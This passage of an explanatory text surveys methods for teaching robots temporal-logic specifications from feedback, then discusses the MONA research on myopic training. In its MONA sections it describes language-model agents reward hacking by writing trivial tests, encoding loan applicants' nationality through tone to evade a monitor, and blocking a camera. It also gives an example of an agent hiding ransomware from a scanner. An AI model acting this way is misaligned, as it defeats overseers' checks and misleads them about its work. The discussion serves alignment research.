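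This mismatch is harmless because the robot is more careful than it needs to be. The study doesn't report the opposite case, in which the trainer wanted the robot to avoid the table and it learned only to reach the charger. But if the two formulas lead to almost the same actions, the score in that case could easily be above 0.9 too. Suppose runs last four moves on average and one run in five crosses the table. If only the move onto the table counts as wrong, then one move in 20 is wrong and the score is 0.95. The robot would pass even though it breaks the rule in one run in five.

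An error-free test of the formula itself would count those runs as failures, and people usually choose temporal logic because it allows such a test. Two of the five missions include a prohibition, so robots that had lost the prohibition may have been counted as successes. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by also reporting how often the learned behaviour satisfied the intended formula, or how many participants taught a formula equivalent to it.

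The lesson plans give another reason to think that some successes were only approximate. Wang and colleagues found that robots often scored well even when the plan was insufficient. In those cases, the mission usually couldn't have been on the robot's list, so the robot had probably learned a different formula that led to similar behaviour on this grid. That formula may be good enough to get a robot to the charger, but it may fail if the owner later moves the furniture, because formulas that produce similar behaviour in one room may not do so in another.

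### Learning without the lessons

The trainer could avoid planning lessons if the robot considered every formula up to a certain length. Roy and Huang (2026) take this approach in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their learner finds a complete run that satisfies one candidate formula but not another, asks the teacher whether the run is acceptable, and removes every candidate that doesn't fit the answer.

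For formulas with six symbols, the same number as in G F (table ∧ F fridge), the method asked for about 19 labels on average, ten of them for initial examples. But it had to generate about 536,000 candidates from only three basic statements. For formulas with seven symbols, the average was 3.9 million. The patrol's fourth lesson needs a list of only a few hundred candidates, because the trainer has already chosen the parts. The lessons therefore save computation and memory but require more planning and clicks from the trainer.

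The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Roy and Huang use formulas for finite runs and a simulated teacher who never makes mistakes. Their learner would permanently discard the right formula after one wrong label. They leave human teachers and unreliable answers to future work, while Wang and colleagues' strongest results are on handling unreliable answers.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 user studies with new participants, and a university research portal lists only nine citations of Wang and colleagues' paper. The success rates therefore come from two groups of 20 people, all using the same small grid, and as few as eight people taught a given mission. Wang later tried an extended version of the method on a physical robot in an apartment, where one participant taught it four missions in 35 minutes using speech instead of buttons.

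## Learning a specification from demonstrations, verdicts on whole runs and language

Trainers in Wang and colleagues' second user study clicked about 246 times per mission because they judged every move. A trainer can instead give one verdict on a complete run. Ankit Shah (not the Shah who analysed COACH's convergence) and colleagues used such verdicts to teach a robot to set a dinner table (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*). The teacher first gives two demonstrations. The robot then performs a run of its own and asks whether it was acceptable. The robot learns an LTL formula, as in Wang and colleagues' study, but keeps a probability for each candidate formula instead of a count of strikes.

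### From demonstrations to a distribution over formulas

Every candidate formula joins clauses of three kinds with "and":

| Kind of clause | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G ¬fork | Never place the fork |
| Eventually | F bowl | Place the bowl at some point |
| Order | ¬bowl U plate | Place the plate, and don't place the bowl before it |

These clauses can't describe a patrol that never ends, because there is no final point at which to judge it and none of the three kinds of clause requires repeated visits.

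Each candidate has a prior probability before the first demonstration. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) give each possible "always" or "eventually" clause a 0.8 chance of being in the formula. They generate the clauses about order separately. One version shuffles the objects and cuts the sequence into chains, with a 0.3 chance of a cut after each object. The order matters only within a chain.

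Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by a weight for each labelled run:

P(formula | runs) ∝ P(formula) × w₁ × w₂ × …

| Teacher's label | Weight if the formula agrees with the label | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 2ᴺ | ε |
| Unacceptable | 2ᴺ / (2ᴺ − 1) | ε |

N is the number of clauses in the formula and ε is a small number. If each clause were equally likely to be true or false by chance, only one of the 2ᴺ combinations would satisfy the whole formula. An acceptable run that satisfies a formula with many clauses is strong support for it, because the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. An unacceptable run that breaks the formula is weak support, because the other 2ᴺ − 1 combinations also break it. When Shah and colleagues instead gave every satisfied formula the same weight, their simulated learner favoured simple formulas that fitted all the demonstrations but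 left out much of the task.

The weights have a drawback, which a small example from the table-setting study illustrates. The robot is considering two formulas:

A: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), with probability 0.3
B: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl, with probability 0.7

The teacher places the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies both A and B. A has three clauses, so its weight is 8, while B has two and a weight of 4. The probability of A rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 8 / (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 0.46. A second identical demonstration raises it to 0.63, and a fifth to 0.93, although none of them contradicts B. A teacher who puts the plate down first out of habit will end up teaching a rule they don't care about.

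Real demonstrations gave a similar result. Shah and colleagues used motion capture to record six people setting a table 71 times, with up to eight pieces. The only required order was large plate, small plate, bowl. With all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon, a rule that people had broken only four times. Shah and colleagues had chosen ε so that one demonstration that broke a rule would cancel four that followed it, so the four exceptions cancel 16 of the other 67, and the remaining 51 still support the rule. *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* (Shah and Shah, 2020) reports that the true formula ranked first with 71 demonstrations, so the extra rule may depend on the choice of prior.

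### Choosing a run to ask about

A verdict can correct such a rule if the robot performs a run on which the candidates disagree. The probability that a run is acceptable is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies, and the robot chooses the run for which this is closest to 0.5. With the original probabilities for A and B, the choice is easy:

| Run | Satisfies A | Satisfies B | Probability of "acceptable" | Expected information |
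|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 bits |
| Bowl only | No | Yes | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
| Any run that places the fork | No | No | 0 | 0 bits |

The robot therefore places only the bowl. If the teacher accepts this, A gets the weight ε and its probability drops almost to zero. If the teacher rejects it, the same happens to B.

Sometimes a robot has to act while it is still unsure of the specification, because nobody is there to answer its questions. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, describe four ways to do this. The robot can follow the most probable formula, satisfy as many candidate formulas as possible, satisfy the candidates with the greatest total probability, or do the same after dropping the least likely ones. For formulas learned from demonstrations, they favour the third, which they call "minimum regret". In the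 example, a robot using minimum regret places the plate and then the bowl, although there is only a 0.3 probability that the plate is required.

This caution does little harm while a plate is available. If the plates run out, the robot can still place the bowl alone, because that satisfies B. A robot that had wrongly become certain of A would have no acceptable run left, and so no reason to place the bowl.

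### Verdicts compared with further demonstrations

Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of teaching in simulated tasks with up to five waypoints to visit and five threats to avoid. Each learner began with two demonstrations and then received between one and six more labelled runs. These were further demonstrations, verdicts on runs the learner had chosen, or verdicts on runs of random actions. They conducted 200 trials for each number of runs.

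Similarity was the number of clauses that the learned and true formulas shared, divided by the number of distinct clauses in the two together. A and B, for example, have a similarity of 2/3. Verdicts on chosen runs gave the highest median similarity, and their lead grew with the number of runs. Extra demonstrations made the learner about as confident, but in formulas less like the true one. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated demonstrations had led it to favour rules that were too strict.

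The simulated demonstrator didn't try to be informative, which favours verdicts over demonstrations. A teacher who deliberately placed the bowl without the plate would rule out A just as well as a verdict would. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah (2021) varied how carefully the teacher selected demonstrations and let the robot choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a verdict. With that choice, the robot could learn the true formula even from a teacher who selected demonstrations poorly.

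Twenty-seven people then taught the physical robot, 15 in person and 12 by remote control during the pandemic. In Task 1, the robot had to place all five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. In Task 2, it had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl and leave out the small plate, while the fork and knife were optional. Each person gave two demonstrations and three verdicts, then watched three test runs.

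| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Participants whose robot made no mistake in testing | 21 | 6 |
| Median similarity to the true formula | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| True formula ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| First-ranked formula wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |

A random order of the five objects would be right one time in six for Task 1, so luck can't explain the test runs. The true formula ranked first for only 16 of the 27 people, but a robot with a formula that is too strict can still set the table correctly every time. The study had no group that gave only demonstrations, so the evidence that verdicts work better comes from the simulation.

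Five runs is far fewer than 246 clicks, but they aren't directly comparable. A demonstration with five objects picks out one of 120 possible orders, which provides up to 6.9 bits of information, and the robot could consider only three kinds of clause. The update also assumes that verdicts are always correct. If a teacher misjudged one run in ten, 27 per cent of sessions with three verdicts would contain at least one mistake. Each mistake has a large effect when ε is small, and there are few other verdicts to offset it.

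### What changes when the feedback covers a complete run

Giving a verdict on a complete run avoids the conflicting clicks in the patrol, because the run includes everything that happened before each move. The trainer has to remember the run but doesn't have to guess what the robot remembers. The trainer's reaction time also doesn't matter, because the verdict comes after the robot has finished.

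The learner, however, has to find the mistake. A verdict gives at most one bit of information, however long the run. If the robot places five objects and the verdict is "unacceptable", the mistake could be in the placement of any object or in the order of any of the ten pairs. Shah's robot can manage with three verdicts because its template limits the possible mistakes and its designers have already defined the propositions.

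Verdicts on whole runs are most useful when judging is much easier than demonstrating. Shah and colleagues also applied their model to simulated air-combat exercises with up to 36 aircraft. A mission commander labelled each exercise by whether it achieved its objectives, and the learned formulas predicted these labels well.

#### Learning the hidden state itself

A learner can also look for the relevant history without any propositions or templates. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, gave a neural network the states and actions of each run and one number for the run as a whole. They assume that this number is a sum of rewards that depend on a hidden state h:

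label = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

R gives the reward at each step, and δ updates the hidden state. The network is an LSTM, which carries a list of numbers from step to step as its memory. Training adjusts R and δ together until the predicted rewards add up to the labels.

In one of their tasks, an agent earns 1 for each step in a treasure zone, but only if it has already visited a key zone. The state contains only the agent's position. Three runs are enough to defeat a learner without memory:

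| Run | Label |
|---|---|
| Key, then ten steps in the treasure zone | 10 |
| Ten steps in the treasure zone, no key | 0 |
| Key only | 0 |

If only these two zones can earn reward, the second run forces the treasure zone's reward to 0 and the third forces the key zone's reward to 0, so the prediction for the first run is 0 instead of 10. A learner with memory can fit all three runs by changing its hidden state at the key.

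On this task, the mean squared error in predicting labels was 7.76 without memory and 0.39 with the best overall version of the memory network. When Early and colleagues plotted this network's memory, the states with and without the key formed separate groups, although no label referred to a key. They then gave agents the learned rewards and memory. In a harder task, a lander had to stay on its pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Agents trained with the best network learned to hover reliably, while those trained with two other memory networks almost never did.

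A program calculated the labels in these experiments, and no people took part. The labels were numbers, so each could carry more than one bit. Early and colleagues also limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that two would be enough. In tests with labelling errors, on all measures but one, they had to swap the labels of at least 30 per cent of the runs before the best network did as badly as the memoryless network did with correct labels.

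With human labels, the hidden state might represent the trainer's mood or memory as well as progress through the task. Early and colleagues intend the method to cover both, but fitting labels alone can't separate a trainer's bias from a real requirement. The hidden state also resets at the start of each run, so it could capture a trainer who gives more weight to the end of a run, but not one whose standards rise from one run to the next.

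### Formulas from ordinary language

Some rules are easy to state but take many runs to demonstrate. Innes and Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of not moving a hand too fast near a fragile object. In their method, the user demonstrates a movement and then writes a formula, such as one that forbids tipping a cup until it is close to the bowl. The robot balances staying close to the demonstration against a score for how badly the movement breaks the formula. An "always" formula is scored at the worst moment of the movement, and an "eventually" formula at the best. The score therefore reflects the size of a partial violation, which ordinary LTL does not measure.

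Wang removed the need to write the formula in the apartment experiment. The trainer says "Go to the table", speech recognition turns this into text, and a neural network translates it into LTL one symbol at a time. The network keeps several partial translations. If it keeps three, they might begin with "eventually", "always" and "and". The robot adds the best complete formulas to any it has stored from earlier commands, and chooses its next move by a weighted vote among them all. Spoken feedback then changes the weights, so it can correct a wrong first translation if the right formula is among the candidates.

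People giving feedback in speech also say things that such formulas can't express. The participant said things like "Turn left, two more steps!", whose meaning depends on where the robot is and which way it is facing. During the third mission, she realised that she had asked for the wrong thing and tried to fix it with long explanations. The network couldn't turn these explanations into correct formulas, but they slowed learning only slightly and added little false evidence.

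Large language models can now translate commands into formulas without being trained on a particular household's commands, but the whole formula has to be right. If a model chose each of the six symbols in G F (table ∧ F fridge) correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole formula right only 74 per cent of the time.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) therefore splits the translation into a series of questions and measures the model's uncertainty about each answer. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a model on examples with known answers to produce a set of answers likely to include the right one. When the model is too uncertain, the system consults a second model and, if necessary, the user. The statistical guarantee applies only to instructions like those used for calibration, so it may not cover a household that uses unusual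 phrases.

### How a user could notice a wrong formula

A program can detect a missing bracket, but it can't tell that a valid formula describes the wrong task. On the grid, a translation could go wrong in ways that are hard to see:

| Instruction | Possible wrong formula | When the user would see the error |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the table, then to the fridge | F table ∧ F fridge | When the fridge is the better first stop |
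| Go to the table without touching the chair on the way | G ¬chair ∧ F table | When the robot later refuses to go to the chair |
| Patrol between the table and the fridge | F (table ∧ F fridge) | After the first trip |

Translating the instruction several times and comparing the results is one possible check. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) examines how consistently off-the-shelf models produce the same or an equivalent formula. Disagreement is a useful warning, but this check can miss errors because a model may misread an ambiguous phrase the same way every time.

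The same study considers two aids for people who can't read LTL. One is a short explanation, written by the model, that links each part of the instruction to part of the formula. The other is a timeline showing when each condition must hold. A timeline drawn directly from the formula is safer in one respect, because a model that misunderstands its own formula could write a convincing explanation that matches what the user wanted but not the formula.

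*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) uses the formula's structure to translate the formula back into precise ordinary language. The formula is written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as speed. Users can compare the translation with what they meant, whereas an earlier interactive system required them to work with pieces of the formula. They still have to notice small differences in wording, such as "never" in place of "until you reach the table".

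A run can reveal such a difference. Suppose the wrong formula leads to a visible mistake in one run out of 20. A user who watches three ordinary runs has a 14 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need to watch 59 for a 95 per cent chance. If the right formula is also among the candidates, the robot can use Shah and colleagues' method to choose a run on which the two formulas disagree, and one correct verdict is enough to tell them apart. But if every candidate is missing the same condition, the robot won't choose a run to test it, and the user has to notice the omission unaided.

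## MONA: approving single steps of language-model agents

If a task specification leaves out a condition, an agent that plans ahead may exploit the omission. An agent that earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want is reward hacking. TAMER's γ of 0 makes this less likely, because the agent doesn't look for routes its trainer never approved. Knox and Stone treated this short-sightedness as a limitation of TAMER, but some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, want it as a safety feature.

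### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In *Abstract approval-direction*, on the website Arbital, he defines such an agent by the score it maximises:

V(a) = how good the human operator would judge action a to be, after reflection

TAMER's rule is similar, except that its trainer judges within a second instead of reflecting. Christiano contrasts approval-directed agents with goal-directed ones, which maximise a written measure of how good the outcome is. In *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, he describes the worry that if goal-directed agents are as smart as people, their goals may shape the future as much as people's goals do. A small mistake in the written goal could have large consequences. An approval-directed agent pursues a distant goal only as far as the operator approves of each action towards it.

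### MONA's objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it on agents built from large language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent chooses the action with the highest expected return:

a = argmaxₐ { r(sₜ, a) + E[γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …] }

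A MONA agent considers only the current step:

a = argmaxₐ [rᴵ(sₜ, a) + rᴬ(sₜ, a)]

Here rᴵ is the step's immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person or a program. To train the agent, the designers record complete runs, cut them into single steps, and treat each step as a separate episode, so nothing that happens later in the run affects the credit for an earlier step.

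MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps together to earn undeserved reward. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its reward combines a language model's rating of the tests, weighted by 0.1, with the fraction of the tests that the program passes.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
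| Varied | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

With γ = 1, the ordinary agent learns to write trivial tests because they make the second step easier. The MONA agent compares only the rewards for the first step, 0.09 for varied tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so it writes varied tests. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as it rates the first step towards it slightly lower than an honest step.

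Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses a step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for that step, for example by making a bad action look good.

They also show how an agent that looks only one step ahead can outperform the expert who approves its actions. If the approval rᴬ equals the value V of the next state under the expert's policy, then rᴵ + rᴬ equals the expert's Q. Choosing the action with the highest Q in every state gives a return at least as high as the expert's, whereas perfect imitation would only match it.

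### Writing tests that are too easy

The first experiment was a full version of the test-writing example. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but it was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program lost 0.002 points per character, which discouraged long answers. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

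Both agents received the same rewards, but only the ordinary agent's training credited the program's reward to the tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent was already writing narrower tests than the MONA agent. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a string, all its test inputs were single words or empty, while the MONA agent included whole sentences.

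By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. This program passed every test and was eight characters shorter than one that called Python's sorting function, which raised its reward by another 0.016 points. Later the agent wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs for each method, the MONA agents earned less training reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests the agents never saw.

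It is less clear why the MONA agent avoided trivial tests. In a podcast interview with co-author David Lindner, Daniel Filan (2025) pointed out that a trivial test can be correct, so the first step should earn full marks either way. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He added that the agent's initial habits would matter if the ratings were equal. His team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests, but something else has to make the agent prefer good ones.

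Gemini was already good at such problems, so the designers told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, to leave room for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues think this instruction affected what the agent explored, so the result may not transfer directly to a model that starts out trying to do well.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second experiment, Gemini summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A separate model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

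The designers generated the applications so that cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality predicted it every time: Welsh applicants were always accepted and English ones always rejected. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agents scored well above this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One summary described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the designers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities across the applications greatly reduced the agents' scores, which confirms that their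 decisions depended on nationality.

The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference to them. They gave up as much as 0.6 points of measured reward per decision, but the designers didn't want an agent to earn that reward. Each method had five training runs.

The monitor probably did not teach the ordinary agents to hide nationality. In one run, the designers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still conveyed it through tone. They suspect that Gemini already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began.

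A further check compared the agent's decisions with those of an untrained copy of Gemini that read the same summaries. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the ordinary agent, so the tone worked by triggering reactions that Gemini already had. Later the agent did considerably better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps. The early strategy needed little coordination, so the boundary between single-step and multi-step hacking is less sharp in practice than in the definition.

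### Blocking a camera

The language-model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a grid to study longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per move, and a run lasts at most 50 moves. A camera ends the run when it sees a box fall in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one box, then pushing both into the hole.

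Suppose the honest solution takes 6 moves and the trick takes 20. The honest solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, while the trick earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Value iteration, the planning method in VI-TAMER, finds the trick if its planning horizon is long enough.

The designers based the approval on the value of each state under a policy that pushes in only one box. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent learned the honest solution. As they lengthened the horizon, the trick became more common. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it could learn the task at some horizons without learning the trick. Without approval, a one-step agent couldn't learn the task.

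The designers also made the trick harder by requiring up to three boxes to block the camera. They found that the agent could then plan further ahead without discovering the trick. A designer could safely allow this extra planning only if they knew how long the shortest trick was, and nobody would know that for a real task.

Another test started with a neural-network agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA stopped this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the honest solution. Since the agent already knew the trick and didn't have to discover it, this is good evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains from using it.

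In all three experiments, the approval came from a language model or from a calculation that already contained the right answer. The experiments provide good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes the incentive to cheat. Because no person gave feedback, they provide little evidence about how well people can judge single steps of a long task.

### Step-level and outcome-level feedback

Researchers who train language models often distinguish feedback on the final outcome from feedback on each step (process supervision). Step-level feedback can show the model where its reasoning went wrong, but it does not make training myopic. The ordinary agents in the test-writing and loan experiments also received step-level feedback, but they cheated because training credited the second step's reward to the first step as well.

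The source of the step-level feedback matters as well. Farquhar and colleagues tried an apparently sensible way of judging a loan summary, which was to give it to a fixed model and use the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent being trained still learned from one step at a time. It soon wrote summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality, and the hack returned. They therefore rank ways of forming approval by how much the approval depends on outcomes, from safest to least safe:

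| How the overseer forms the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the step |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
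| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the reward | The step may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real outcome and credits earlier steps | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be the best choice in many cases, and the main language-model experiments used it.

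Outcomes could also gradually begin to influence approval again when designers train a series of agents. A human overseer who reviews the results of each round may notice that summaries with a certain tone lead to accurate decisions, and start to approve of that tone without knowing why it works. Each new approval would still be a prediction, but it would reward a hack from an earlier round. The experiments kept the overseer's standards fixed, so they don't test this possibility.

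Overseers who rate actions without seeing the outcomes lose a chance to correct their own mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 method by Liang and colleagues that shows overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. It aims to reduce sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Sycophancy can succeed in a single step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep basing feedback on overseers' predictions and deal with single-step problems in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking answers.

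### Has approval already solved credit assignment?

Before MONA, critics and defenders of myopic training had debated on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, whether approval offers any advantage over reward. The critics pointed out that a designer can convert any approval function M into a reward function R with the same best behaviour:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

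Take the robot that starts three moves from the table, with γ at 0.9. If the overseer's approval for the three moves towards the table is 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the rewards are:

0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0
0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0
1 − 0 = 1

This is the original programmed reward, 1 for arriving and 0 for every other move. An ideal learner would therefore behave the same way with either signal.

Defenders replied that the conversion discards useful work. The approval of 0.81 already takes into account that the table is three moves away, so the learner only has to predict that number. With the converted reward, the learner has to work out again which early moves led to the 1. Defenders also expected small mistakes to do less damage in approval than in reward. A mistake in reward can add up when an agent repeats a loop, as in a positive circuit, whereas a mistake in approval matters only where it changes which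 action ranks first.

The critics answered that someone still has to judge whether each action is good. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give that step a reward of 0 and wait for the reply before deciding whether the email was good. An overseer who gives approval has to decide at once. Waiting until the end of the run to judge each step would bring back the incentive to manipulate, because an overseer whom ten steps have persuaded that the result is excellent will approve all ten.

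Approval does solve credit assignment for the learner, but only because the overseer has already solved it. In the loan experiment with the fixed decision-maker, judging steps by their results brought the hack back even though the learner was myopic, which supports the critics' warning.

### What an overseer can foresee

Predicting outcomes can also go wrong. Filan raised an argument that the alignment researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020 about an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. If the overseer imagines propaganda and finds it persuasive, or expects it to sell well, the overseer may approve the first paragraph.

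Lindner accepted that such behaviour could earn the most approval, but thought training was unlikely to produce it, because the agent would already have to be planning to manipulate the overseer. Filan was less sure, since a small accidental step towards manipulation might earn a little extra approval and so become more common.

Filan thought the danger is greatest at a middle level of foresight, when an overseer foresees a step's attractive result but not the harm behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to approve of the step, and one who also foresees the harm will disapprove. Lindner thought this middle level unlikely in a person who imagines how a plan will unfold, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

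Filan gave a harder example, in which an agent hands its task to another program or a company. The overseer may rightly expect this to meet the target without being able to tell how. Lindner replied that approving the step would in effect reward the agent now for the later outcome, and that his team had no general way to design approval that avoids this.

### Plans that nobody would approve

An overseer who can't see why a good plan works won't approve it, so the agent won't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn.

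Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example showed less of a loss. Commentators found the move unusual but took it seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves discovered by computers are harder to appreciate, though he thought looking about ten moves ahead was often enough. He suggested training a Go program on approval from a player at the level of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that player. Lindner liked the idea and expected such a program to play well above human level, because people can judge moves better than they can invent them. He made the same argument about research, where he often recognises a good proposal he would not have thought of himself.

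The three experiments don't measure this drawback. In each, the ordinary agent earned its extra reward by cheating, so giving up that reward was an improvement. A fair test would need a task in which some of the plans that overseers reject are better.

### How large a step should be

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In some runs of the test-writing task, the agent wrote good tests and then a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The designers discouraged this with the penalty for long programs.

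They argue that such hacks are easier to catch because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer. That depends on the size of the step, which the designer chooses. A step could be one click, one message or a whole program. Larger steps require fewer judgements and let the agent plan more within each one, but make it easier for the agent to hide something. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, provided that no single step could do unacceptable harm.

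In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they considered those systems weak enough for developers to find and correct reward hacking as it appeared. They expected this approach to stop working as agents became more capable, and warned against training an ordinary agent to satisfy the monitor meant to catch it. In their example, an agent that has to make money discovers that it can email ransomware. If a scanner detects the malicious code and training penalises the agent for it, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the code unless doing so made the step look better to the overseer.
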